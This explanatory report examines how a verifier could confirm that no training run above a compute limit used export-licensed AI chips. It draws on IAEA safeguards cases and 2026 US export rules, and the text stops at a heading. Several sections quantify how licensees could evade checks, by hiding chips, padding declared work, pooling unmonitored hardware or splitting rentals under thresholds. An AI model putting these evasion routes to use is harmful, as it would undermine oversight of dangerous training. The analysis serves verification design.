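# Proving that no prohibited AI training took place on licensed chips

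## What must be shown to prove that no prohibited run took place

AI chips are processors that perform simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, where fast network links let them work together on one task. The United States restricts exports of the most capable chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce. A BIS licence can set conditions on what happens to the chips after delivery. Some US controls already depend on how chips are used later. A rule of November 2026 applies to foreign data centres that begin to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and it counts linked data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

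A licence could also let a company abroad buy chips on condition that it does not train a very large AI model on them. The company (the licensee) would then have to show that no licensed chip took part in a training run above the permitted size during the year. The party that checks this (the verifier) might be the licensing government, its auditor or an international body.

### Training, inference and a compute limit

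An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, the chips process a body of data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that shapes the behaviour of an existing model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions. The same chips can do all three, and a licensee may have good commercial reasons for each.

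The usual measure of a training run is its total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute limit caps the total for one run, and a run above the cap is prohibited. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats such a cap as an imprecise proxy for danger, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and because fine-tuning and inference carry risks of their own. The cap is still attractive because a verifier may be able to check it. The licence has to count all the training that went into one set of weights towards one total. Otherwise, a licensee could train a model to just under the cap, stop, and resume some weeks later under another project name, exceeding the cap in total while each run stayed below it.

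*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides checks on exported chips into checks on their location, their user and their use. A compute limit is a condition on use. The proof requires knowing that a chip is in the right building and belongs to the right company, but this is far from sufficient, because the chip can join a prohibited run without being moved.

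### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

To prove that a particular training run did happen, a licensee can give the verifier the code, the data and copies of the weights saved during the run. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the run on trusted hardware and compares the results with the saved weights. If they match, the licensee has proved that the run happened, even if it has lost or withheld other records.

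A licensee cannot prove that no prohibited run took place just by producing genuine documents, because the run may be recorded in a document it did not produce. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof: a state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to show that it lacks one. The licensee therefore needs to show completeness, meaning that nothing is missing from a list or record. Checking that the existing entries are true cannot establish this.

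Limits on computing power make part of the proof easier, because a known set of chips can do only so much computation in a year. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of that capacity the licensee can tie to permitted work, the less remains for anything undeclared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early design for chip monitoring built on the same idea, in which proving that a forbidden run did not occur depends partly on proving which other runs did. One missing chip or log entry would disprove a claim that nothing is missing, but a prohibited run could have taken place only if the gaps together were large enough to hold one.

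### A worked example

How large that is can be calculated. Take a licensee with 100,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run. Shavit puts the H100's peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the example credits each with 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 40% of the peak. A day has 86,400 seconds, and one chip working for one day (a chip-day) therefore yields

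4×10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46×10^19 FLOP.

A run at the limit takes 10^26 ÷ (3.46×10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days. The fleet has 100,000 × 365 = 36.5 million chip-days in a year. The run would therefore take 7.9% of the fleet's annual capacity, equivalent to the whole fleet for 29 days or about 7,900 chips for the full year. If the evidence leaves more than this share unexplained, there is room for a prohibited run. A licensee that says a tenth of its chips stood idle has to prove it, because otherwise 10% of capacity is unexplained, which is enough for such a run.

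The 7.9% figure assumes 40% efficiency. Shavit instead assumes that the cheating party uses every FLOP the chips can deliver, so the same run takes only 1.2 million chip-days and the tolerable gap shrinks to 3.2%. A verifier who expects a skilled opponent has reason to use a figure between the two. The compute limit matters more than the efficiency assumption. At a limit of 5×10^26 FLOP and 40% efficiency, a run needs about 40% of the fleet's chip-days for the year, so evidence far too coarse for the lower limit would be enough.

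### Four requirements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases verification on declarations that are both correct and complete. It distinguishes undeclared use of known data centres from the use of hidden ones, and warns that small violations of different kinds can combine. For a licence, four things must therefore be shown: the inventory is complete, the activity records are complete, those records have been interpreted correctly, and the licensed chips were not pooled with outside hardware.

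The proof requires **a complete inventory** of the chips the licensee holds, listing each chip's identity and location. The later steps depend on this list, because a chip missing from it has no log to examine. Avellar and Grunewald observe that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Checking labels is not enough to confirm the count. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had set out non-working replica servers, complete with serial-number stickers, to replace machines already shipped illegally to China. In the worked example, the conclusion would still hold with a shortfall of a few dozen chips, but not with a shortfall of 7,900.

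Activity records must be complete, covering the whole period for every chip on the list. A log that is accurate for eleven months and blank for the twelfth proves very little, because the fleet could finish a run at the limit within the blank month. Some proposals seek completeness by recording at a point that all work must pass through. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier captures and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre but keeps only a hash, a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can recover the content. The licensee must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints, so that unexplained traffic stands out.

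The verifier must interpret the records correctly, because even a complete record can mislead. The licensee may have described a training run as inference, or described it truthfully and hoped the verifier would not recognize it as prohibited. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Scher and Thiergart argue that signals from outside the chip are a poor guide to whether a run was training or inference. Both consist of basic arithmetic, and a determined state could accept some 20% slower training if that made it look like inference.

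The proof must show that no licensed chips were pooled, meaning combined in a single run with hardware outside the monitoring. If 4,000 outside chips contribute all year at equal efficiency, they supply 1.46 million chip-days, about half of what the run needs. The licensed fleet then has to supply only the other half, so the tolerable gap in its accounts falls from 7.9% to 3.9%. The gap falls in proportion to the outside contribution and reaches zero at about 7,900 chips, because that many could complete the run alone. A run wholly on outside chips would not breach the licence, but one that also used a few hundred licensed chips would, and their absence would barely show in the fleet's accounts.

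| Limit (FLOP) | Useful FLOP per second per chip | Outside chips helping all year | Chip-days needed from the licensed fleet | Share of the fleet's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4×10^14 | none | 2.9 million | 7.9% |
| 10^26 | 4×10^14 | 4,000 | 1.4 million | 3.9% |
| 10^26 | 10^15 (peak) | none | 1.2 million | 3.2% |
| 5×10^26 | 4×10^14 | none | 14.5 million | 40% |

Four thousand unmonitored chips is a modest assumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms or to owners in China, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. Satellites may not find these chips either, because the paper reports a detection threshold of about 10 megawatts, or roughly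 10,000 H100-class chips in one place. The 4,000 unmonitored chips in the example would fall below that threshold, and so would the 7,900 that need no help.

Outside hardware may also belong to other licensees. Several owners could each contribute a small fraction of their chips to a shared run, and an audit of any one of them would find little wrong. Shavit proposes monitoring all owners together, as if they were a single owner with a very large stock of chips, but no licensee can arrange that by itself.

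The four requirements share one budget. In chip-days, the condition for ruling out a run at the limit is

unlisted chips × 365 + unrecorded time + misread time + outside help < 2.9 million.

Suppose the licensee holds 2,000 chips more than the 100,000 on its list, 2% of the listed chips' time has no record, the verifier misreads another 2%, and 2,000 outside chips contribute all year. Each gap comes to 730,000 chip-days, a quarter of what a prohibited run needs, and an auditor who looked at only one might well let it pass. Together they make 2.92 million, just enough for a run. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer in which the threshold for each check is half the overall threshold. That covers two gaps that add up but not four, so a verifier who treats all four requirements as independent would have to set a lower threshold for each.

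### Two routes to the conclusion

Scher and Thiergart identify two ways to show that known chips did not carry out a large training run. The licensee can show that the chips were incapable of it, or that enough of their chip-hours were used for something else.

The simplest way to show that chips could not have trained a model is to show that they had no power, and a verifier can confirm from the electricity supply that a data centre is off. Licensees will want a milder restriction that lets them use their chips. One option is to divide the fleet into small groups, for instance of 128 chips, and cap the data that can pass between them. Answers to users are short texts that fit under the cap, but the constant exchange of updates in ordinary large-scale training does not. If the cap works, the verifier need not know what each group was computing, so the licensee can keep its code and weights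 private. However, methods of training over slow links keep improving, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips can safely go unmonitored. The restriction must also hold continuously. Proof that the cap was in place on the day of an inspection does not cover the rest of the year, so the verifier still needs complete records, in this case of the cables and switches.

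The other route is compute accounting. The licensee keeps a register of everything its chips did, and the verifier confirms enough of it, for example by re-execution, which means rerunning declared work on trusted hardware. Subtracting the confirmed chip-hours from the total must leave too few for a prohibited run. As in financial accounting, a licensee might use one job to account for two sets of chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an accounting design for negative claims that includes a guard against such double counting.

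Padding is harder to rule out because legitimate training also includes extra computation. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually perform 1.5×10^25. A licensee that claimed this overhead without incurring it would free a third of the chip time it had declared. If it did this on a quarter of the example fleet's work, it would free about 8% of total capacity, enough for a run at the limit. Re-execution would confirm that the declared result was genuine but could still miss the spare time.

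*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) defines β as the largest hidden computation that a power measurement cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. This hidden-compute bound is useful for any kind of evidence. For the example fleet over a year, with no outside help, β must be below 0.079 to rule out a prohibited run.

The routes work well together, and combining them is probably the realistic choice for a large licensee. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips are under limits that verifiably prevent large training, accounting has to cover only the other 40,000. Those chips provide 14.6 million chip-days a year, and a prohibited run would use about 20% of them. The accounting for these chips can therefore be considerably rougher than accounting for the whole fleet.

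### How much confidence the verifier can ask for

None of this yields certainty. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told legislators considering a treaty to ban a class of missiles that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Harack and colleagues cite this remark in setting their own standard. The verifier has to decide how much doubt to accept, and for a training limit that decision has two parts.

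One part is the detection probability, the chance that the checks would expose a prohibited run if there were one. Shavit uses 90% in the calculations for inspecting random samples of chips. A 90% detection probability doesn't make the verifier 90% sure that the licensee complied, because that also depends on how likely the verifier thought a violation was before the checks. Suppose it put the chance of a violation at 10%, and the checks catch 90% of violations and never flag a compliant licensee. After a clean result, the chance of a violation is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. If the verifier had started at 50%, the same result would leave the chance at about 9%. The verifier therefore needs stronger evidence from a licensee it distrusts than from one it trusts to be equally sure that each complied.

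The proof must also specify the smallest run worth detecting. A licence may forbid every run above 10^26 FLOP, but a run that exceeds the limit by 0.1% leaves almost no evidence of the excess. In Shavit's scheme, traces from the first 10^26 FLOP don't show a violation, because the licensee could lawfully have stopped there, and the guarantee of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier that wants the guarantee to begin at 10^26 FLOP can set its working threshold at half that figure, but this requires more inspections.

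How well a set of checks works depends on the opponent. Work in this field usually assumes what the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to still appear compliant. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) adopts the same model for rival states under an agreement to restrain AI development. The model also suits a licensee, which has a supply of chips to lose. Such a party will admit inspectors, because refusing them would look like guilt. It will keep its records in good order and put the violation wherever detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that the detection probability of a whole system is roughly that of its weakest part. If a verifier has a 99% chance of noticing false logs but a 30% chance of noticing hidden chips, this opponent will hide chips, and the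 system will catch it about 30% of the time.

The assumption does not cover a licensee that is willing to be caught. A run at the limit takes 29 days on the whole fleet, so a verifier who examines the evidence once a year may learn of it many months after the model is finished. Shavit notes that the weights can by then have been copied without a trace. The licensing government can refuse further chips, but it cannot reverse the training. A verifier worried about an open violation has to examine the evidence more often than once a month, or set its alarm at a fraction of the limit so that it goes off during the run.

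## How nuclear inspectors conclude that nothing is undeclared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more practice than any other body in judging whether something is absent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material to the agency and lets inspectors check the declaration. Like the verifier of a chip licence, the inspectors must judge whether the declaration is complete.

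### Correct declarations and complete ones

For its first two decades of work under the treaty, the agency was mainly an auditor. Inspectors counted fuel assemblies, weighed containers, sealed stores and compared the results with the operator's books to test whether a declaration was correct. Completeness became a separate concern only in the early 1990s. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history that the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recorded with IAEA veterans, describes a long discussion in the offices of Director General Hans Blix about whether a correct declaration implied a complete one. The officials decided to call a declaration correct if the state has what it says it has, and complete if the state has diverted none of the declared material and has no undeclared material or activities.

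*Perspectives on the DPRK* (2019), a briefing from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research institute, says the International Atomic Energy Agency's objectives include detecting undeclared production at declared facilities and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Access to known buildings does little to reveal hidden ones, whether they contain uranium or chips.

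### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to verify the declared material there. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, and some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

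The routine inspections were meant to check whether Iraq's declarations were correct, so inspectors went where Iraq had declared something to inspect. The standard agreement allowed the agency to request a special inspection elsewhere, but Dimitri Perricos, a former senior inspector, recalls in the PNNL history that nobody was using the clause, because a request implied suspicion of the state. A chip verifier that only re-executes declared jobs would likewise miss undeclared ones.

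### North Korea, 1992

In its first declaration to the agency, North Korea reported separating a very small amount of plutonium, a weapons material extracted chemically from used reactor fuel. *Presentations by David Albright* puts the amount at roughly 100 grams. Waste samples from the processing plant suggested that North Korea had separated much more, perhaps enough for one or two weapons.

Plutonium comes in several isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should therefore match. North Korea's did not, and Blix compared them to two gloves that don't fit. The North Koreans had let inspectors wipe surfaces and take samples freely. Perricos says in the PNNL interviews that they did not know how much a laboratory could learn from a smear, because the agency had acquired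 the technique only shortly before, through its work in Iraq.

The second part of the case was a sequence of satellite images, shown to the agency's board, in which a waste site disappeared under earth, grass and newly planted trees. The board backed a request for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. Rich Hooper, another veteran in the PNNL history, thinks the meeting mattered more because it changed what information the agency could use. Until then, the board had held that the agency should not use information that only some states could provide. Afterward, the agency routinely used intelligence from third parties.

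The contradiction proved that the declaration was wrong but did not show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The inspectors could show from a few samples that the declaration was incomplete, but to verify a complete one they would have needed a full production history, which North Korea did not give them.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In October it submitted its inventory, which included hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the assembly of its member states, had asked Director General Hans Blix to verify that the inventory was complete. His inspectors therefore had to work out how much enriched uranium the country's plants had ever produced.

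Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits it into a small stream with more of that isotope, which reactors or weapons can use, and a large leftover stream with less, called depleted uranium. Enrichment doesn't destroy uranium-235, so the amount that goes in must equal the amount in the two outputs plus losses. If the recorded input is more than the amount in storage and waste, some enriched uranium may be elsewhere.

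The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the balance did not close at either of the two plants. The likely cause was poor measurement of the depleted uranium. Managers had measured the enriched product carefully but had run no formal measurement programme for the depleted uranium because it was worth so little. In an illustrative plant that has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, misjudging the uranium-235 content of the depleted stream by only 0.025 percentage points shifts the balance by about 25 kilograms. The IAEA treats that much uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon.

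The team therefore needed a second estimate that did not depend on the balance. It used the older plant's operating records, which show how much the plant could have produced. They covered electricity consumption, which parts of the plant were running and when, the settings, and what went in and came out. The team made random checks across the whole period and examined in detail the stretches where output had fluctuated. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared production.

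Luck played a large part, because safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African papers went back to the mid-1970s. The team had to recreate 15 years of operation with hand calculators. It also had to rule out forgery. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, analysed ink and paper samples and arrived at the same dates, according to the PNNL account. Hooper never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the quirks of the people who kept them.

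In September 1992 the IAEA announced that the team had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president disclosed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had later dismantled them. The treaty had not required South Africa to declare this past programme, and the country had melted down the uranium from the weapons and returned it to the civilian stock days before its safeguards agreement took effect. The inventory had therefore included the material all along, but not its earlier use in weapons. The quantity was still suspicious. Perricos remarks that nobody makes so much highly enriched uranium just to fuel one research reactor, and that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself.

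The 1992 wording can be checked against the disclosure. The team had visited a military site at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, seen a metal building with a concrete floor, taken samples, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed two shafts there in 1976 and 1977 for underground tests. The finding was accurate because no explosion had taken place, but a reader who took it to mean that the site had nothing to do with nuclear weapons would have been wrong.

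The same document describes how another year of work reduced the discrepancy at the older plant. Technical reports explained, for example, chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. The team went through many thousands of records and matched serial numbers on surviving weapon parts with logbooks. Gaps remained, as South Africa had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium it supplied to the weapons programme because it regarded both as ordinary metal. The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. This took almost two years and more than 150 inspections, even though South Africa opened any site on request.

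### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, in May 1997. The protocol gives the agency a legal right to much of what it had obtained in the early 1990s through pressure or goodwill. States accept it voluntarily, in addition to their safeguards agreements.

The Additional Protocol widens a state's declaration beyond nuclear material. The state must also report its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the use of every building on a nuclear site, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of listed equipment. A secret enrichment plant needs designers, parts and a building before it holds any uranium, so these extra declarations give inspectors more chances to notice a contradiction.

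Inspectors also gain access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. There they can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the cloths for analysis of single particles. Enrichment plants shed uranium dust, and the isotopes in a grain of it reveal how far the plant has enriched the uranium. A state with the Protocol in force must allow this sampling, which North Korea allowed without knowing how much it could reveal.

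The agency's mandate can be as wide or as limited as the parties agree, as Carlson notes in a March 2020 report for the North Korea website 38 North. A verifier's powers under an export licence depend on its text in the same way. If the licence gives the verifier access to the chips but not to the network switches, the power meters or the purchasing department, the verifier will have to ask for voluntary access to these later.

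### State evaluation and the broader conclusion

The IAEA draws a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, through a process it calls State evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the state provides, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources and reports from other states. Analysts compare the streams, so a state that wants to hide a plant has to keep its declarations consistent with inspectors' samples and other countries' trade records, not all of which it controls. For the open-source stream, a database gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item by hand.

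In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. If its evaluation is unfinished or the state has no Protocol, the agency concludes only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. According to a table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the broader conclusion rests on finding no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities.

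The agency thus infers that nothing is undeclared from having found no sign of it. This inference is justified only if the search would probably have found a sign, and the published wording gives no probability for that. This is why the agency withholds the conclusion from so many states that it doesn't accuse of anything. For 2025 it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the board, while its evaluation of 63 others with both agreements in force was still under way. The conclusion is also not permanent. The agency again could not draw it for Ukraine, because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. This is not Ukraine's fault, and a blameless licensee whose monitoring equipment failed would likewise be left without proof.

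### How far the comparison holds

Uranium and plutonium persist, as do their traces. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA still demands explanations for nuclear material at three undeclared locations, which it links to a programme that ran until the early 2000s. Computation leaves no comparable trace. If a chip was used for a prohibited run in March and for customer queries in April, new data has overwritten its memory and the heat from the run has gone. An electricity reading may survive, but only if a meter recorded it at the time.

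A verifier can balance chip-days on paper by comparing capacity with declared work, as in the worked example. But inspectors in South Africa could also weigh the uranium and compare it with the books, whereas a chip verifier has no stock of past computation to weigh and must rely on records for every entry about past work. The South African method that transfers best is the estimate of what the plant could have produced, because it also combined known equipment with its running time. Its weak spot may transfer too, since a data centre will probably keep careful records of the hours it bills to customers and poorer ones of idle time, failed jobs and maintenance, where a prohibited run would be easiest to hide.

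Digital logs also lack the ageing ink and paper, and the quirks of handwriting, that can expose a forgery, so a licensee can write a log today and date it last year. The remedy is for the licensee to commit to each record by handing over a hash of it when it makes the record, so that any later change can be detected. This has to start on the first day of the licence because a licensee cannot create the commitments afterwards, whereas South Africa could prove its past with papers it had kept by chance.

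In June 2026, a year after attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, the IAEA (2026) announced that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If inspectors return, they may still find and measure that material, and finding it missing would also be informative. A verifier that returns to a data centre after a year without records, however, will find the same chips whether or not they were used for a prohibited training run.

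After checking South Africa's remaining weapons records, the inspectors took them into the desert by the truckload and burned them so that nobody could use them to rebuild the programme. They could not prove that no copies existed, and Perricos admits in the PNNL history that he does not know whether any did. Model weights are easier to copy than truckloads of paper, so a licence is better aimed at the training run than at the files it produces.

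People remember, though, and the agency used interviews as one of its sources in South Africa. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among six layers of verification for AI, and consider them the most ready for use because they need little new technology. How well they work is unclear because it depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

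The strongest reply to the objection about traces is that chips are physical objects and few firms can make advanced ones. South Africa mined its own uranium and developed its own enrichment process, whereas a licensee has to buy its chips from a supplier that can count what it sold. A complete inventory is therefore easier to achieve for chips than it was for uranium, although it would not show what the chips were used for. Krawec proposes a hardware inventory report modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear facilities submit, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no central authority can compel companies to file one. A government that licenses chips can make the report a condition of sale.

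## What United States chip export rules require licensees to show in 2026

The US government already requires paperwork for many chip sales. Most of it comes from two BIS rules, one from January 2026 and one in force since 19 November 2026. A May 2025 policy statement explains how older controls apply to AI training. All three documents mainly govern who may receive chips or use them remotely, and none caps the total computation of a training run. They focus on restricted companies, which are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

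### How renting became the issue

In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly mention rented computing, so Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

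In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS warned that exporters may need a licence under its general controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence if they know that a data centre will train a model for a restricted company and that the model will be used for either purpose. Exporters have to act on what they know about the customer, but nobody has to keep a record of training runs.

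BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered some renting. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's examples, one of which is a data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user and has more than 50% of the total computing power. A restricted company that rented 40,000 of the example fleet's 100,000 chips would not be the main user, but it could still complete five training runs at the limit in a year with those chips.

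### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of license applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. BIS used to presume that it would refuse these applications, but it now decides case by case if the exporter certifies a list of facts. The exporter is the applicant, so it gets much of its evidence second-hand from the company that will hold the chips.

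The rule defines the eligible chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), with a ceiling of 21,000 for this route. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its TPP is the same.

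The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes, describe the buyer's procedures for checking its customers, and list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. It must also describe the physical security at the site.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The clause restricts only who may receive the weights. It does not limit model size or require a list of the models trained. A verifier who found weights elsewhere would still have to show that these particular chips had produced them.

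The rule requires technical evidence only of the chips' performance. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm their speed, memory bandwidth and connection bandwidth, and it may test a representative sample of each batch. The test cannot show what the chips do after delivery, but it supports the capacity figure in a compute account, since a chip faster than declared could do more undeclared work.

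The exporter must also show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received. This helps a little with the inventory because it caps the licensed supply of each product to the whole country, but the cap can be high. If US customers had received 200,000 H200s, exporters could send 100,000, which is the size of the example fleet and enough for a dozen runs at the limit each year.

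A Chinese company without military ties could therefore buy 7,900 H200s, train its own model on them for a year, and reach 10^26 FLOP without contradicting any of these certifications. BIS would have to add a condition to the individual licence to forbid this.

BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. One established method is the end-use check, in which officials visit a recipient to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. The January rule does not set a number of visits, and a visit cannot show what the chips computed earlier.

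### The trigger of 12 million TPP

The November rule extends the controls to data centres outside the restricted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to keep restricted companies from using American chips to train advanced models. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group.

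At 16,000 per chip, the trigger comes to 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same conversion, citing the news site TechCrunch. At the worked example's efficiency of 40%, these chips deliver in a year

750 × 365 × 3.46×10^19 ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP,

or roughly a tenth of the example limit. They would need more than ten years to complete one run at 10^26 FLOP. Even at their full theoretical speed they would reach only about a quarter of the limit in a year.

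The trigger is strict enough to be useful. A verifier who knew that restricted companies never had more than 750 H100s in total could rule out a prohibited run by those companies without checking what they computed. This is the first of Scher and Thiergart's two routes, in which the chips are incapable of the run. It works only for restricted companies. A permitted company with 100,000 chips can train a model for itself without approaching the trigger, because none of its capacity goes to a restricted company.

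TPP also measures the speed available, regardless of how much the chips are used. Offering a restricted company 800 H100s crosses the threshold even if the chips sit idle, while running 700 for years does not. An operator therefore needs only a customer contract and a list of chips, not activity records, to show that it is under the threshold.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. Legal 500 describes access for "companies" in the plural, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If the count is separate for each customer, eleven restricted companies could each rent 740 chips in one data centre and together have 8,140, enough for a training run at the limit within the year.

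### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay under the trigger by dividing a customer's chips among several sites. The rule therefore counts "linked data centers" as one, even if the link is only digital. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

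This definition is the closest the rules come to requiring that nobody pool licensed chips with outside hardware. BIS has recognised that chips should not be counted building by building. But the definition depends on how the operator has connected its sites, and its purpose is to total the chips that restricted companies can use. A customer might rent 700 chips from each of twelve unrelated operators and coordinate them over the internet, with every contract below the threshold. The rule also does not require a permitted company to account for unlicensed chips that might work alongside its licensed ones.

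### Knowledge, and what happens when a customer will not answer

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", a legal term that includes having reason to know. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the test applies at the time of the transaction. An exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and be able to produce it for BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Katten says the exporter can still proceed if it first resolves the doubt.

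Under this presumption, a missing answer counts against the exporter, as a proof of absence requires. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid knowledge would be not to ask. However, the exporter can remove the presumption with adequate information about who its customers are, even if it has no record of what they ran.

Training matters to the rule in one respect, because the control also covers a data centre that serves a company outside the restricted countries if that company is training models for a restricted company, helping to train them, or supplying it with models. Holland & Knight observes that exporters will therefore have to look further into their customers' business. They have to find out whom each customer trains models for. The amount of computation a run used does not matter, so the control could apply to one customer but not to another running identical jobs on identical chips.

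If, after delivery, a data centre begins to serve restricted companies above the trigger, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing and keep a record of the notice. Data centres that were already above the trigger have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. In all these cases the operator is expected to notice the change and apply, and BIS learns of it from the application. The written notice makes it harder for an operator to claim it did not know the rule, but it does not help BIS find an operator that does not apply.

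One exemption in the rule resembles the licence condition in the worked example because it depends on how the chips are used. It covers computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content but do not generate anything new. To claim the exemption truthfully, a company must be sure that the chips did nothing else. The supporting report to BIS lists the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks the supplier made, and it would be the same if the chips also did other work.

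### The monthly reports

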